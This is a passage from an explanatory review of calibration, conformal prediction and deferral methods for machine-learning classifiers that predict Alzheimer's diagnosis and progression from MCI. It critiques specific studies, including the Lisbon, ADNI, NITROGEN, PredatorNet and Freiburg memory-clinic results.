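| Venn-ABERS, merged | 17% (93%, 94%) | 26% (89%, 93%) | 17% (80%, 90%) |

The proportion of correct labels must lie between sensitivity and specificity. With calibrated probabilities, it would be at least 90% in every cell, apart from chance variation. The naive Bayes probabilities were far too high. Of every 100 patients, 86 received a probability of at least 95%, and about 14 of those 86 labels were wrong, when calibrated probabilities would have given no more than about 4 errors. The neural network was worse, with 72% to 76% of its labels correct at the same threshold.

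Logistic regression did much better without any correction. The shares at the 90% and 95% thresholds imply that its average confidence for the 41% of patients was at least 93%, and 88% to 92% of its labels were right. It was at most slightly overconfident, and recalibration mainly reduced the number of patients who got an answer.

Platt scaling gave naive Bayes no probabilities of 90% or more, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that it does not suit this classifier. The lower probabilities were partly justified. If nearly certain labels are right 84% of the time, most of them should have a probability of about 84%. The rest of the problem probably arose because the researchers fitted Platt's curve to the classifier's probabilities. On that scale, 99% and 99.999% are almost the same number, so the curve could not separate clear cases from less clear ones. Isotonic regression, which uses only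 the order of the scores, identified some patients for whom 90% was justified. Fitting Platt's curve to the log odds might have done so too.

No method was best for every classifier. Venn-ABERS worked well for naive Bayes but not for this SVM, where between 80% and 90% of the labels were right. The SVM result comes from about 68 patients, so chance may explain part of the shortfall.

### Conformal prediction on nine held-out patients

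A conformal predictor returns the set of all outcomes that would not be too unusual for the patient. Suppose a clinic wants these sets to contain the true outcome for at least 80% of patients, and has nine held-out patients with known outcomes.

The program first scores how unusual each held-out patient's real outcome was. Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, takes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that outcome. Someone who progressed after being given a 90% risk scores 0.10, and someone who stayed stable after being given the same risk scores 0.90. Suppose the nine scores are

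0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85

The new patient's real outcome has a score too, though nobody knows it yet. If the patient comes from the same population, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth held-out score, 0.60, which becomes the cut-off. The program then tries both outcomes and keeps those that score 0.60 or less:

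| Probability of progression | Score for "progresses" | Score for "stable" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | progresses |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | both |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | stable |

A prediction set that contains both outcomes rules nothing out, so the clinic should defer that patient. With a lower cut-off, a set can also be empty because both outcomes look too unusual. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) mentions abstaining in both situations.

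With only two outcomes and this score, the procedure amounts to deferring every patient whose probability lies between 40% and 60%. Korolev's group deferred patients between 30% and 70%, but they chose those limits themselves. A conformal predictor calculates its limits from held-out patients and a target error rate.

A stricter target makes the sets larger, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains. The cut-off for 90% sets is the ninth score, 0.85, so the set for the patient with a 30% risk now contains both outcomes. Nine patients are too few for 95% sets. The clinic would need at least 19, and until then every set would contain both outcomes.

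### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over new patients and over the held-out samples the clinic might have drawn. About 95% of all 95% prediction sets contain the right disease, but the chance for a particular patient may be higher or lower. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D, and overstates the guarantee by reading this as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them.

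Subgroups can differ in the same way. If 90% of 1,000 sets are right, they could be right for 855 of 900 patients with no previous stroke (95%) but only 45 of 100 patients who have had one (45%). In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller gaps when they tested predicted ranges for future Alzheimer's biomarker measurements, rather than sets of diagnoses, on 400 people from ADNI and 658 from another cohort, OASIS-3. The ranges met their target on average but fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 checks. Among ADNI participants with more severe symptoms, ranges meant to contain the true values 90% of the time did so 83% of the time.

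One remedy is a separate cut-off for each subgroup, but this requires enough held-out patients in each. If the program uses the largest score in a group of n patients as the cut-off, its prediction sets contain the true answer with probability n/(n + 1), which is only 80% for four patients. Zhong and colleagues found that separate cut-offs reduced coverage to 56% for ADNI participants with two copies of ApoE ε4, against a target of 90%. They restored most of the lost coverage by pooling scores across different splits of the data and never letting a subgroup's range become narrower than the general one.

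For a clinic that defers ambiguous cases, a more immediate problem is that the guarantee does not apply separately to the patients who get an answer. A set with both outcomes always contains the real one, so all the errors fall on the other patients. In Bondade's study of 741 ADNI patients with MCI, about 70% received a single outcome. If the sets missed the real outcome for 10% of all patients, about 10 of every 70 single-outcome answers would be wrong, or 14%.

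The guarantee also requires new patients to resemble the held-out ones. Bondade trained a model on ADNI's first phase, where 51% progressed within four years, and applied it to 411 later participants, of whom 18% did. The sets were right for 96.9% of them, above the 90% target, though, as Bondade notes, no theorem guarantees this after such a change. But the sets were less helpful than that figure suggests. About 73 of these patients progressed, but only about 15 of the 411 received the single answer "progresses". At least 58 of the 73 therefore got an ambiguous set or were wrongly predicted to stay stable.

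Bondade presents this as the first conformal guarantee for predicting progression from MCI, but *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, a review based on an April 2021 literature search, already lists a study of this problem by Pereira's group.

### A doubt about the Lisbon prediction sets

Pereira and colleagues recommend conformal prediction sets over the other methods, partly because the sets are guaranteed to include the true outcome at a chosen rate, but their published figures are hard to reconcile with that guarantee. Naive Bayes labelled 79% of the Lisbon patients correctly, so 80% sets built on it should contain a single outcome for almost everyone. The paper reports a single outcome for only 39%. Between 87% and 90% of those outcomes were right, so at most 5% of all patients received a wrong one, whereas 80% sets should miss the true outcome for about 20%.

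The most likely explanation is that the program kept only outcomes with a p-value above 0.80, when an 80% set should keep every outcome with a p-value above 0.20. The p-value, which the paper uses in place of a cut-off, is the share of scores, including the new patient's own, that are at least as high as the new patient's. Keeping only outcomes with p-values above 0.80 would leave most sets empty. The researchers also tried answering only when a patient's largest p-value reached 0.80, and almost the same share of patients, 40%, got an answer. If this explanation is right, the theorem guarantees only that at least 20% of the supposed 80% sets contain the real outcome. Either way, the accuracy among patients who got an answer was observed in the study, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

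### Combining the methods

Different methods left different patients without an answer, so the researchers combined them. For each patient, the combined program gave the answer of whichever pair of classifier and method was most certain. They tried four selections of pairs, shown here at the 90% threshold with sensitivity and specificity in brackets:

| Pairs included | Share answered, Lisbon | Share answered, ADNI |
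|---|---|---|
| All | 98% (71%, 76%) | 99% (76%, 79%) |
| Best method for each classifier | 40% (83%, 90%) | 43% (88%, 93%) |
| All except the known bad ones | 53% (85%, 90%) | 67% (83%, 90%) |
| Conformal predictors only | 28% (94%, 94%) | 32% (99%, 97%) |

Taking the most certain answer gives overconfident classifiers the most influence, which probably explains the poor result when every pair was included. This selection also undermines the paper's claim that the version with only conformal predictors keeps its guarantee. Each predictor's error rate applies to its own sets, and picking the most certain set for each patient afterwards can favour sets that are wrong.

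The researchers designed the last two selections after seeing the Lisbon results, so ADNI is the fairer test of them. But they retrained the classifiers on ADNI patients, so this did not test the Lisbon program on new people. Among 100 ADNI patients, the conformal version gave an answer for 32 and got about one wrong. The version without the known bad pairs gave an answer for 67 and got about nine wrong. The 35 extra answers included about eight errors, an accuracy of about 77%, which is no better than these classifiers usually achieved when they answered for every patient.

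The combination of the best methods also did not clearly improve on logistic regression, the simplest method in it. In Lisbon, logistic regression alone gave predictions for 41% of patients with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 92%, at least as good as the combination. A clinic would also find it much easier to check one logistic regression than a combination that relies on different methods for different patients.

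It is also unclear whether prediction sets help doctors more than probabilities do. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds no clear account of how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. In the example with nine patients, those with risks of 41% and 59% get the same set, "both", although a doctor might want to treat them differently.

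### Built-in or corrected probabilities

Challis and colleagues prefer the built-in probabilities of a Gaussian process to Platt scaling. They call Platt scaling ad hoc because it ignores how uncertain the score is, and say it produces "meaningless results on small datasets".

The first objection is sound. When two patients have the same mean score, a Gaussian process can give the first a probability of 88% and the second 78%, because it is less certain of the second patient's score. Platt scaling gives patients with the same score the same probability. If the two kinds of patient are equally common and the Gaussian process is right, a well-fitted Platt curve gives them all 83%, which is calibrated on average but too low for the first group and too high for the second.

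The evidence on small samples is mixed. Kuss and Rasmussen's crab experiment supports Challis and colleagues, because an SVM with a fitted curve sometimes gave the wrong class a high probability. But Bondade fitted Platt's curve to about 205 of the later ADNI patients, only about 36 of whom had progressed, and the Brier score on the other 206 improved from 0.140 to 0.117. Much of that gain probably came from lowering the average predicted risk, since the model had been trained on a group in which half the patients progressed.

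The correction was imprecise, though. It changed the calibration slope from 1.72 to 0.68, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 1.00, so probabilities that had been too close to 50% probably became too extreme. (A slope above 1 normally means that probabilities are underconfident, although Bondade calls the original ones overconfident.) Isotonic regression had a similar Brier score, 0.120, but a slope of only 0.14, perhaps because it gave some patients probabilities near 0% or 100% based on very little evidence.

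Recalibration doesn't always help in larger tests either. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied it to 21 kinds of classifier on general data tables. Platt scaling reduced log loss by about 10% on average but improved it in only half of the cases. Venn-ABERS reduced it by 14% and helped in 63% of cases. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, helped most often, in 67%. Some of the strongest classifiers usually got worse. One possible reason is that the data set aside for recalibration could not be used for training, which would matter in a study with a few hundred patients.

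Built-in probabilities are only as good as the model behind them. Naive Bayes also derives its probabilities from Bayes' theorem, but in Lisbon they were badly overconfident because the method wrongly treats tests as independent. Gaussian processes make weaker assumptions but can also be miscalibrated. In *Calibrated simplex-mapping classification*, Heese, Schmid and colleagues (2021) describe Gaussian process classifiers as intrinsically calibrated, yet on the one data set for which they published calibration curves, the Gaussian process classifier's was the worst of four. On artificial data with four classes, it labelled 92% of cases correctly but gave the right class an average probability of only 45%. These were not medical data, and the researchers were promoting a rival method. Young's raw probabilities, which were too high until he corrected them, are more relevant to the clinical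 problem.

Recalibration on a large enough separate set of patients can make almost any classifier's probabilities match the observed frequencies in the population those patients came from, but it cannot add information that the classifier's score lacks.

A clinic can combine the two approaches by recalibrating a Gaussian process, as Young did, and still using the variance to spot unusual patients. These studies did not test whether the built-in probabilities are better to start with. Pereira and colleagues did not include a Gaussian process among their six classifiers, and Challis and colleagues compared their Gaussian process with an SVM only on the labels, without recalibrating the SVM's scores.

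## Neural networks that report their uncertainty

By 2026 most researchers in this field had moved from SVMs and Gaussian processes to neural networks, which pass a scan or a table of test results through many layers of adjustable weights. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that convolutional networks, which search images for local patterns, had largely replaced older methods in the brain-scan studies it reviewed. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) reports that some specialised networks distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with almost 99% accuracy under controlled conditions.

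Networks have practical advantages over kernels. A kernel needs a rule for how similar two scans are, and one such rule, applied to half a million voxels, left most of Ayhan and Raghavan's probabilities near 50%. A network learns which patterns matter from the training scans. It can also start from weights learned on ordinary photographs or unlabelled scans, which helps when few patients have a diagnosis. Training time for a standard Gaussian process grows roughly with the cube of the number of patients, whereas a network can learn from them in small batches.

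Chen and colleagues find that the newest designs have no consistent advantage over older networks. These designs are transformers, which weigh every part of the input against every other part, and foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. In a comparison of 15 designs that they describe, some convolutional and hybrid networks beat the transformers, but scans of the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.

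A neural network's probabilities are often too close to 0 or 1, because training rewards the network for pushing patients' scores further apart even after it has labelled them all correctly.

### Temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles and entropy

**Temperature scaling** is the simplest correction. With two possible diagnoses, the network produces a score z, and the sigmoid σ turns it into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides the score by a constant T:

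P(disease) = σ( z / T )

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on separate patients with known diagnoses. With T = 2, a probability of 98% becomes 88%, and 60% becomes 55%. The predicted labels and the order of the patients stay the same, so an unusual scan with a probability of 98% gets the same 88% as a typical one.

**Monte Carlo dropout** is meant to identify unusual scans. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units, say a fifth, at every step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Software normally turns dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same scan through the network perhaps 50 times. Each run uses a slightly different set of units and gives a slightly different probability. The average is the prediction, and the spread is a measure of uncertainty. This requires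 only one trained network, but the spread depends partly on the share of units switched off, which engineers choose.

An **ensemble** consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights or on different random samples of the patients. Their predictions are usually similar for patients like those in the training data and may differ for unusual patients, whose diagnosis the training data did not determine. But all the networks can make the same mistake, for example on patients with hippocampal sclerosis if the training data include almost none.

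**Predictive entropy** converts a probability p into a single measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 at a probability of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. For a single network and two diagnoses, it adds nothing to the probability, because it only measures how close p is to 50%. It is more useful with an ensemble:

| Patient | Probabilities from five networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the five entropies |
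|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| B | 95%, 90%, 80%, 20%, 15% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The difference between the last two columns measures disagreement among the ensemble's members. For patient A it is zero, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, judging by this ensemble. For patient B it is 0.41, which points to epistemic uncertainty.

### Withholding answers when tests are missing

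Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues built a transformer called NITROGEN for patients who have not had every test. It gives missing values no weight, whereas other software often fills them in with typical values, which can make a patient look more ordinary than they are. NITROGEN also compares each patient's record with the others in the same batch, much as a kernel does, but with a learned measure of similarity. A patient's probability can therefore depend on which other records are in the batch, which is awkward for a clinic that sees one patient at a time.

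The researchers trained the network on ADNI records of cortical thickness, age, sex, education, ApoE genotype, and amyloid and tau in spinal fluid. About 70% of the records had no spinal fluid results. The 7,858 records came from repeated visits by 1,776 people, and the researchers kept each person's records together when they split the data.

They tested a rule for withholding answers in a program that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The program gives no answer if the entropy exceeds 0.9, which corresponds to any probability between about 32% and 68%. Korolev and colleagues had used almost the same range, 30% to 70%, without calculating an entropy.

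NITROGEN's addition is to raise the entropy when tests are missing:

adjusted entropy = entropy × (1 + 0.4 × importance of the missing tests)

The importance of a type of test is its share of the total effect on the network's predictions. It is estimated by shuffling the test's values among patients and measuring how much the predictions get worse. The adjustment raised the average entropy by only about 4%, from 0.428 to 0.446. Since spinal fluid was the only type of data often missing, its absence probably raised a record's entropy by about 6%. For those records, the withheld range would widen to about 28% to 72%.

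| Rule | Records answered | Accuracy, answered | Records withheld | Accuracy, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 882 | 86.2% | 0 | |
| Entropy | 774 | 89.3% | 108 | about 64% |
| Adjusted entropy | 756 | 90.0% | 126 | 63.5% |

Most of the benefit came from ordinary entropy. The adjustment raised accuracy by another 0.7 percentage points and reduced the share of records answered by 2 points. It withheld 18 more records, about 7 with wrong labels and 11 with right ones. Those records had probabilities near 30% or 70%, so about 5 of the 18 labels would have been wrong even with perfect calibration. A slightly stricter threshold on ordinary entropy would probably have worked almost as well, but the paper does not compare the two rules at the same share answered.

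Even this small gain may be overstated. The researchers chose the factor of 0.4 using the same 882 records, which include repeat visits. The task also left out patients with MCI, who are much harder to classify. When the researchers used their models to separate healthy people, patients with MCI and patients with Alzheimer's, the AUC for recognising MCI on ADNI test data was only 0.55 to 0.65.

Raising the uncertainty can also count a missing test twice. If a network is calibrated for patients without a spinal fluid test, its probabilities for them already account for the missing result. The researchers acknowledge this possible overlap, but point out that the reason for an uncertain answer affects what the clinic should do next. Staff can order an informative test that is missing, whereas a patient who has had every test may need a specialist. Software could tell staff which test is missing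 without changing the probability.

The researchers also applied the ADNI-trained models, without retraining, to the Australian cohort AIBL and to OASIS-3. The AUC for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people was 0.90 to 0.92 in AIBL but only 0.69 to 0.72 in OASIS-3, where calibration became worse for every model. Lower prevalence can't fully explain this. Alzheimer's patients provided 43% of the training records but only 15% of those in OASIS-3 and 14% of those in AIBL, and most models remained reasonably calibrated in AIBL. NITROGEN had the lowest calibration error in OASIS-3. The published results for withholding predictions come from ADNI, so they do not show whether the same threshold would catch the additional errors in OASIS-3.

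### A forecast distorted by oversampling

*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) describes a network that uses a patient's past visits to predict the next diagnosis and simulate 200 possible courses over the next five years. The data came from 2,039 ADNI participants. The network's balanced accuracy for the next diagnosis was 88.3%, compared with 87.1% for a much simpler network that used only the latest visit. Both networks received the current diagnosis as an input, which makes the task easier because many diagnoses do not change between visits.

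The simulated diagnoses had expected calibration errors of about 0.095 for normal cognition, 0.040 for MCI and 0.034 for dementia. Of the people to whom the model gave a 20% to 30% chance of remaining cognitively normal, a substantially higher proportion did.

A likely cause is that the researchers oversampled patients whose diagnosis changed, showing these cases to the network more often than they occurred. Suppose 10 of 100 healthy people with similar records develop MCI by their next visit. If each of those 10 appears four times in training, the training data contain 40 changes and 90 stable cases, and the network learns a risk of 40/130, or 31%, instead of 10%. Its estimated probability of remaining normal falls from 90% to 69%.

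In general, showing a network examples of change k times as often multiplies its predicted odds of change by k, so dividing those odds by k reverses the effect. For example, a predicted 25% chance of remaining normal means the odds of change are 3 to 1. If k = 4, the corrected odds are 0.75 to 1, and the chance of remaining normal is 57%. An error of this kind would produce the pattern that Hariharan and colleagues found.

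Without oversampling, a network may learn little about the rare patients who progress. But the researchers did not train a version without it, so its share of the error is unknown. Two other design choices make normal cognition seem less likely. The training penalised errors about dementia more heavily, and the simulation never lets anyone return from MCI to normal cognition, although some patients do. The simulated patients with MCI also reached dementia too quickly, after a median of 2.0 years instead of the usual 3 to 5. Hariharan and colleagues attribute this to an excess of late visits in the training data.

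Underestimating the probability of normal cognition also cannot explain the whole error of 0.095. Each patient's three probabilities add up to 100%, so a shortfall for normal cognition must appear as an excess for MCI or dementia, and the errors for those two add up to only 0.074. If all three figures come from the same records, some of the probabilities for normal cognition must have been too high.

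### An ensemble on patients from another cohort

To separate the two sources of uncertainty, Hariharan and colleagues trained five networks on different random samples of the training data. For a forecast test score, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each network + variance between the networks' averages

The first part of the uncertainty represents the unpredictability of the disease, and the second represents disagreement among the networks. On 300 patients from OASIS-3, balanced accuracy fell from 88% to 75%. The estimate of disagreement rose by between 21% and 47%, depending on the measurement, as a useful warning of distribution shift should, while uncertainty within the networks changed by less than 10%.

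Disagreement also helped to identify errors. The 30% of records with the most disagreement contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses. If a quarter of all diagnoses were wrong, as the balanced accuracy suggests, the error rate would be about 50% in that group and 14% in the rest. A clinic that sent only that group to a specialist would still act on many wrong diagnoses.

The clinic may not need five networks for this. In Korolev's study, a cut-off on the probability from a single classifier deferred 27% of patients and caught slightly more than half of the errors. The figures are not directly comparable because the task and cohort were different. Hariharan and colleagues do not report how well the predicted probability would have found the errors in OASIS-3, nor do they give a calibration error for that cohort.

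Missing tests may have hidden some of the uncertainty. OASIS-3 lacks several cognitive scores that the model uses, so the researchers gave every patient the ADNI average for each missing score, which made patients look typical on tests they had not taken.

The paper's breakdown by diagnosis shows the most disagreement for patients with dementia and the least for healthy people, but these figures also need caution. They imply an average disagreement about 1.7 times the overall figure in another table, so either one of the tables is wrong or they cover different parts of the forecasts.

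### Two accuracies for PredatorNet

*PredatorNet* (Deenadayalan and Shantharajah, 2026) describes a convolutional network that sorts MRI slices into four groups, from no dementia to moderate dementia. The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 0.948 and close calibration, but a table that should contain calibration results gives an accuracy of only 0.712.

The most likely explanation is a mislabelled table. It contains no measure of calibration, and seven of its nine figures are identical to those in the paper's results for a second dataset, a public collection of OASIS scans. (Those results do not include the other two measures.) So the higher accuracy comes from the original dataset and the lower one from patients elsewhere:

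| Measure | Original dataset | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.712 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.948 | 0.695 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.862 |
| Calibration reliability | 0.991 | not reported |

Deenadayalan and Shantharajah attribute the drop to different scanners, imaging procedures and image processing. Data leakage probably also contributed. In one passage they say they kept all the slices from each participant together, but in another they leave strictly verified separation of participants to future work. The test set also contains almost exactly a fifth of the images in each of the three largest groups, which would be surprising if whole participants had been kept together.

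The origin of the images is uncertain too. The paper describes both public and clinical sources, but its totals of 3,200, 2,240, 896 and 64 images match a dataset from the website Kaggle that Huang and colleagues list. Two other tables give PredatorNet accuracies of 0.752 and 0.864, and the paper does not explain how they relate to the 0.966.

The calibration result applies only to the original dataset. If calibration reliability means 1 minus the expected calibration error, that error was about 0.009, so the network's average confidence must have been within a percentage point of its 96.6% accuracy. To be equally well calibrated on the OASIS scans, the network would have needed an average confidence of about 71%. If its average confidence had stayed near 97%, the calibration error would have been at least 0.25.

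The paper also combines seven measures into a "Clinical Trust Score", which was 0.949 on the original dataset. Calibration counts for 10% of the score and stability on unusual data for 5%. If calibration reliability fell from 0.99 to 0.70, the score would drop by only 0.03, so a clinic could easily miss a serious calibration problem.

### How rarely studies check calibration

Most studies of these networks do not examine calibration. Huang and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of methods for making classifiers work on new scanners, in new clinics or in new languages. Of these, 31 used brain scans, 10 brain-wave recordings, 15 eye tracking, 14 speech or text, and 13 a combination. Huang and colleagues describe calibration, predictive uncertainty and abstention (also called deferral) as "largely absent" from this literature, but they don't say how many of the studies reported them, so the finding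 is a broad judgement and not a measured rate. It is also limited because a single reviewer selected the studies and 14 of the 15 eye-tracking studies were not about Alzheimer's.

The gap matters especially here because these methods are meant for places unlike those where the classifier was trained. Huang and colleagues warn that calibration often worsens in a new setting even when accuracy does not fall, and they recommend rechecking it whenever engineers adapt a classifier to a new site. Chen and colleagues report a similar gap for deep learning on MRI, noting that calibration had not been established for three of the nine original studies in their main table, including two that tested their networks on another cohort.

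Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also state their confidence as part of the text they generate. If a model writes that it is 90% sure of a diagnosis, that figure may not match the probabilities it calculates internally or the proportion of such diagnoses that are right, so the stated figure needs its own calibration check. Huang and colleagues list several studies that used language models to recognise Alzheimer's from speech transcripts, with accuracies from 81% to over 90%, but they report no calibration results or stated confidence for these studies. Some of the studies used Llama 2, a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

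Several of the standard transcript collections used for such checks are widely available online, and Huang and colleagues warn that language models may have been trained on them. A model could then be correct and confident about those patients because their transcripts were in its training data, an advantage it would not have with a new patient in a clinic.

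## A scan classifier against radiologists and in a memory clinic

Most of the tests described so far used volunteers from research cohorts, often the same cohort that supplied the training data. Stefan Klöppel and his colleagues ran two harder tests. In 2008 they found that an SVM did at least as well as radiologists who read the same scans. They later applied an SVM trained elsewhere to patients at a memory clinic, and it did much worse.

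### Six radiologists and an SVM

Klöppel, Stonnington and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of dementia diagnosis*, gave six radiologists MRI scans that their SVM had already classified. All six had at least six years of experience. Brain scans made up more than 40% of the daily workload for the four neuroradiologists and less than 5% for the two general radiologists. For each scan, the radiologists chose one of two diagnoses and rated their confidence as low, intermediate or high. Pathologists had confirmed every case of dementia, which is rare in this field.

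| Task | Scans | SVM | Radiologists, median | Radiologists, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy, average age 80 | 40 | 95% | 89% | 65% to 95% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, average age about 64 | 28 | 93% | 83% | 80% to 90% |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal degeneration | 37 | 89% | 71% | 63% to 83% |

Frontotemporal degeneration is a group of diseases that damage the front and sides of the brain and mainly affect behaviour or language. Distinguishing it from Alzheimer's was the hardest task for the radiologists and the one on which the SVM had its largest lead. The radiologists' figures for this task come from the paper's abstract, but the results table gives a median of 69% and a range of 57% to 84%. The abstract's range matches that of a second reading, in which five of the radiologists knew each patient's age and had seen a third of the diagnoses.

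The SVM labelled 33 of these 37 scans correctly and the best radiologist labelled 31, so its lead over a good specialist could easily be due to chance. Radiologists who read more brain scans did better on this task and on the older group. This pattern is weak evidence because there were only six radiologists, but it fits the idea that software helps most where expertise is scarce.

The conditions favoured the SVM in some ways. It had trained on scans like those in the test, whereas the radiologists saw example diagnoses only for the younger group and had no medical history or cognitive test results. The test also had only two possible diagnoses, each correct for about half of the scans, which no clinic can assume.

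The radiologists' one clear advantage was that they were right whenever they reported high confidence. A GP who received their reports could have acted on the confident ones and looked for more evidence on the rest. The same GP could not have told the SVM's four wrong labels on the hardest task from its 33 right ones. The paper ends by calling for probabilistic methods that would attach a level of confidence to each decision.

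A perfect record means less when it covers few cases, though. If 30 confident answers were all correct, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

### The Freiburg memory clinic

For the Freiburg study, Klöppel and colleagues trained SVMs on more than 1,600 scans from ADNI, the Australian cohort AIBL and four memory clinics, none of them from the scanner in Freiburg. One SVM classified scans as Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia (which often causes hallucinations and movement problems) or healthy ageing. Another, trained only on ADNI, predicted progression from MCI.

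The clinic screened 1,303 patients between 2011 and 2014, and its doctors requested an MRI scan for 342. The main results come from 134 patients with dementia, of whom 122 had Alzheimer's and 12 had frontotemporal dementia. Four more had Lewy body dementia, too few to assess. The researchers also recruited 18 healthy volunteers.

| Task | AUC, training data | AUC, Freiburg |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy or any dementia | 0.97 | 0.97 |
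| Alzheimer's or any other group | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Frontotemporal dementia or any other group | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Progressing or stable MCI | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The SVM still recognised healthy people almost perfectly, but memory clinics seldom need help with that. Its AUC fell by about 0.2 when it had to identify which disease a patient had, which is what a clinic needs to know.

Some of that fall comes from a change in the comparison group. The people without Alzheimer's in the training data were mostly healthy, so the AUC of 0.96 mainly measured how well the SVM told Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. In Freiburg, almost half of the comparison group had another dementia. The training AUC was therefore a poor predictor of performance in a clinic, even before accounting for differences in scanners or patients.

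Only 28 of the 132 patients with MCI who entered the study had usable follow-up, and 12 of those 28 progressed. In predicting progression, clinicians who had seen the test results, the scan and a neuroradiologist's report reached an AUC of 0.81, against 0.73 for the SVM. With so few patients, the standard error of the SVM's AUC is about 0.10, which is too large to tell which predicted better. At its standard threshold, the SVM correctly classified only 3 of the 12 patients who progressed and 15 of the 16 who stayed stable.

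### Predictive values and the clinicians' confidence

The researchers decided in advance that the software would count as useful if it could give at least one diagnosis to 15% of patients, with a positive predictive value above 90%, or rule one out for 25% of patients, with a negative predictive value above 95%. The positive predictive value is the proportion of patients given a diagnosis who have it, and the negative predictive value is the proportion of patients with a diagnosis ruled out who don't have it.

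The progression classifier did not reach 90% or 95% at any threshold. At the standard threshold, 3 of its 4 predictions of progression and 15 of its 24 predictions of stability (63%) were correct.

When a separate SVM was used to distinguish Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, its positive predictive value for Alzheimer's was always above 90%. But 91% of these patients had Alzheimer's, so a program that gave everyone that label would also have exceeded 90%. The positive predictive value did rise with the SVM's score, which suggests that the score carried some information. The negative predictive value was always low, so the clinic could not rely on the software to rule Alzheimer's out.

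Even the more accurate SVM of 2008 would have had this problem. In that study, 18 of its 21 "frontotemporal" labels (86%) were right. With the same error rates on Freiburg's 12 frontotemporal patients and 122 others, it would have given that label correctly to about 11 people and wrongly to about 20, so only 36% of the labels would have been right.

The clinicians recorded how sure they were before and after seeing the MRI scan. They were certain about the type of dementia in 42% of cases before the scan and 80% after. For progression from MCI, the figures were only 10% and 29%. The clinicians therefore needed the most help with progression, where the software had failed to meet the researchers' standard.

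The doctors predicted progression most accurately when they were most confident, and the same had been true of the radiologists' diagnoses in 2008. The doctors' confidence was unrelated to whether the SVM was right about the same patient. If that holds beyond these 28 patients, a doctor can't use their own doubts to guess where the software is wrong.

### Why accuracy fell

Huang and colleagues divide distribution shift into three kinds. In covariate shift the measurements change, for example because a different scanner produces different images. In label shift the proportions of the diagnoses change. In concept shift the relation between measurements and diagnosis changes, which can happen when a clinic uses different criteria or sees patients with different illnesses or at a different stage of disease. The Freiburg data differed from the training data in all three ways.

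The scanner is a plausible cause. Freiburg used a faster scanning protocol than the training centres, which can alter measured brain volumes. The training scans of dementias other than Alzheimer's also came from very few scanners, so the SVM could partly have learned to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. This would have raised its accuracy on the training data but would not have helped in Freiburg.

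Poor scans and other brain diseases seem to have little effect on accuracy. It hardly changed when the researchers repeated the comparison of Alzheimer's with frontotemporal dementia after removing 24 poor scans, and again after removing 34 patients with another brain disorder. With only 12 frontotemporal cases, though, they could have missed a moderate effect.

Mixed disease is harder to rule out. The software turned the SVM's scores into four probabilities that add up to 100%, for example 78% Alzheimer's, 10% healthy, 8% frontotemporal and 4% Lewy body. A patient with both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease, a common combination, therefore can't get a high probability for each, and may instead get two moderate ones that look the same as those from an unclear scan. Some Alzheimer's patients in Freiburg did get high probabilities for another dementia, but the researchers could not tell whether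 these patients had two diseases or the software was wrong.

Patient selection probably made the task harder too. Patients with a typical history tended to get a CT scan, which was available the same day, so those who had an MRI were harder to diagnose than the clinic's average patient. Errors in the clinical diagnoses could also have lowered the measured accuracy, but the AUC did not change when the test included only patients with a PET scan that supported their diagnosis.

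The study can't show how much each of these causes contributed to the drop. A later paper, *Voxel-wise deviations from healthy aging for the detection of region-specific atrophy* (Klöppel, Yang and colleagues, 2018), describes software that doesn't need training scans of every disease. It compares each brain region with the same region in 362 healthy people, adjusting for age, sex and head size. It detected hippocampal atrophy with an AUC of up to 0.95, judged against two expert neuroradiologists. But finding atrophy does not establish its cause, so someone still has to make the diagnosis.

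### Correcting a probability for prevalence

A clinic can correct for label shift with simple arithmetic. Suppose a pattern of atrophy appears in 40% of people with Alzheimer's and 10% of people without it. In a training sample of 500 people with the disease and 500 without, 200 of the first group and 50 of the second have the pattern. A calibrated classifier therefore gives people with the pattern a 200/250, or 80%, probability of Alzheimer's.

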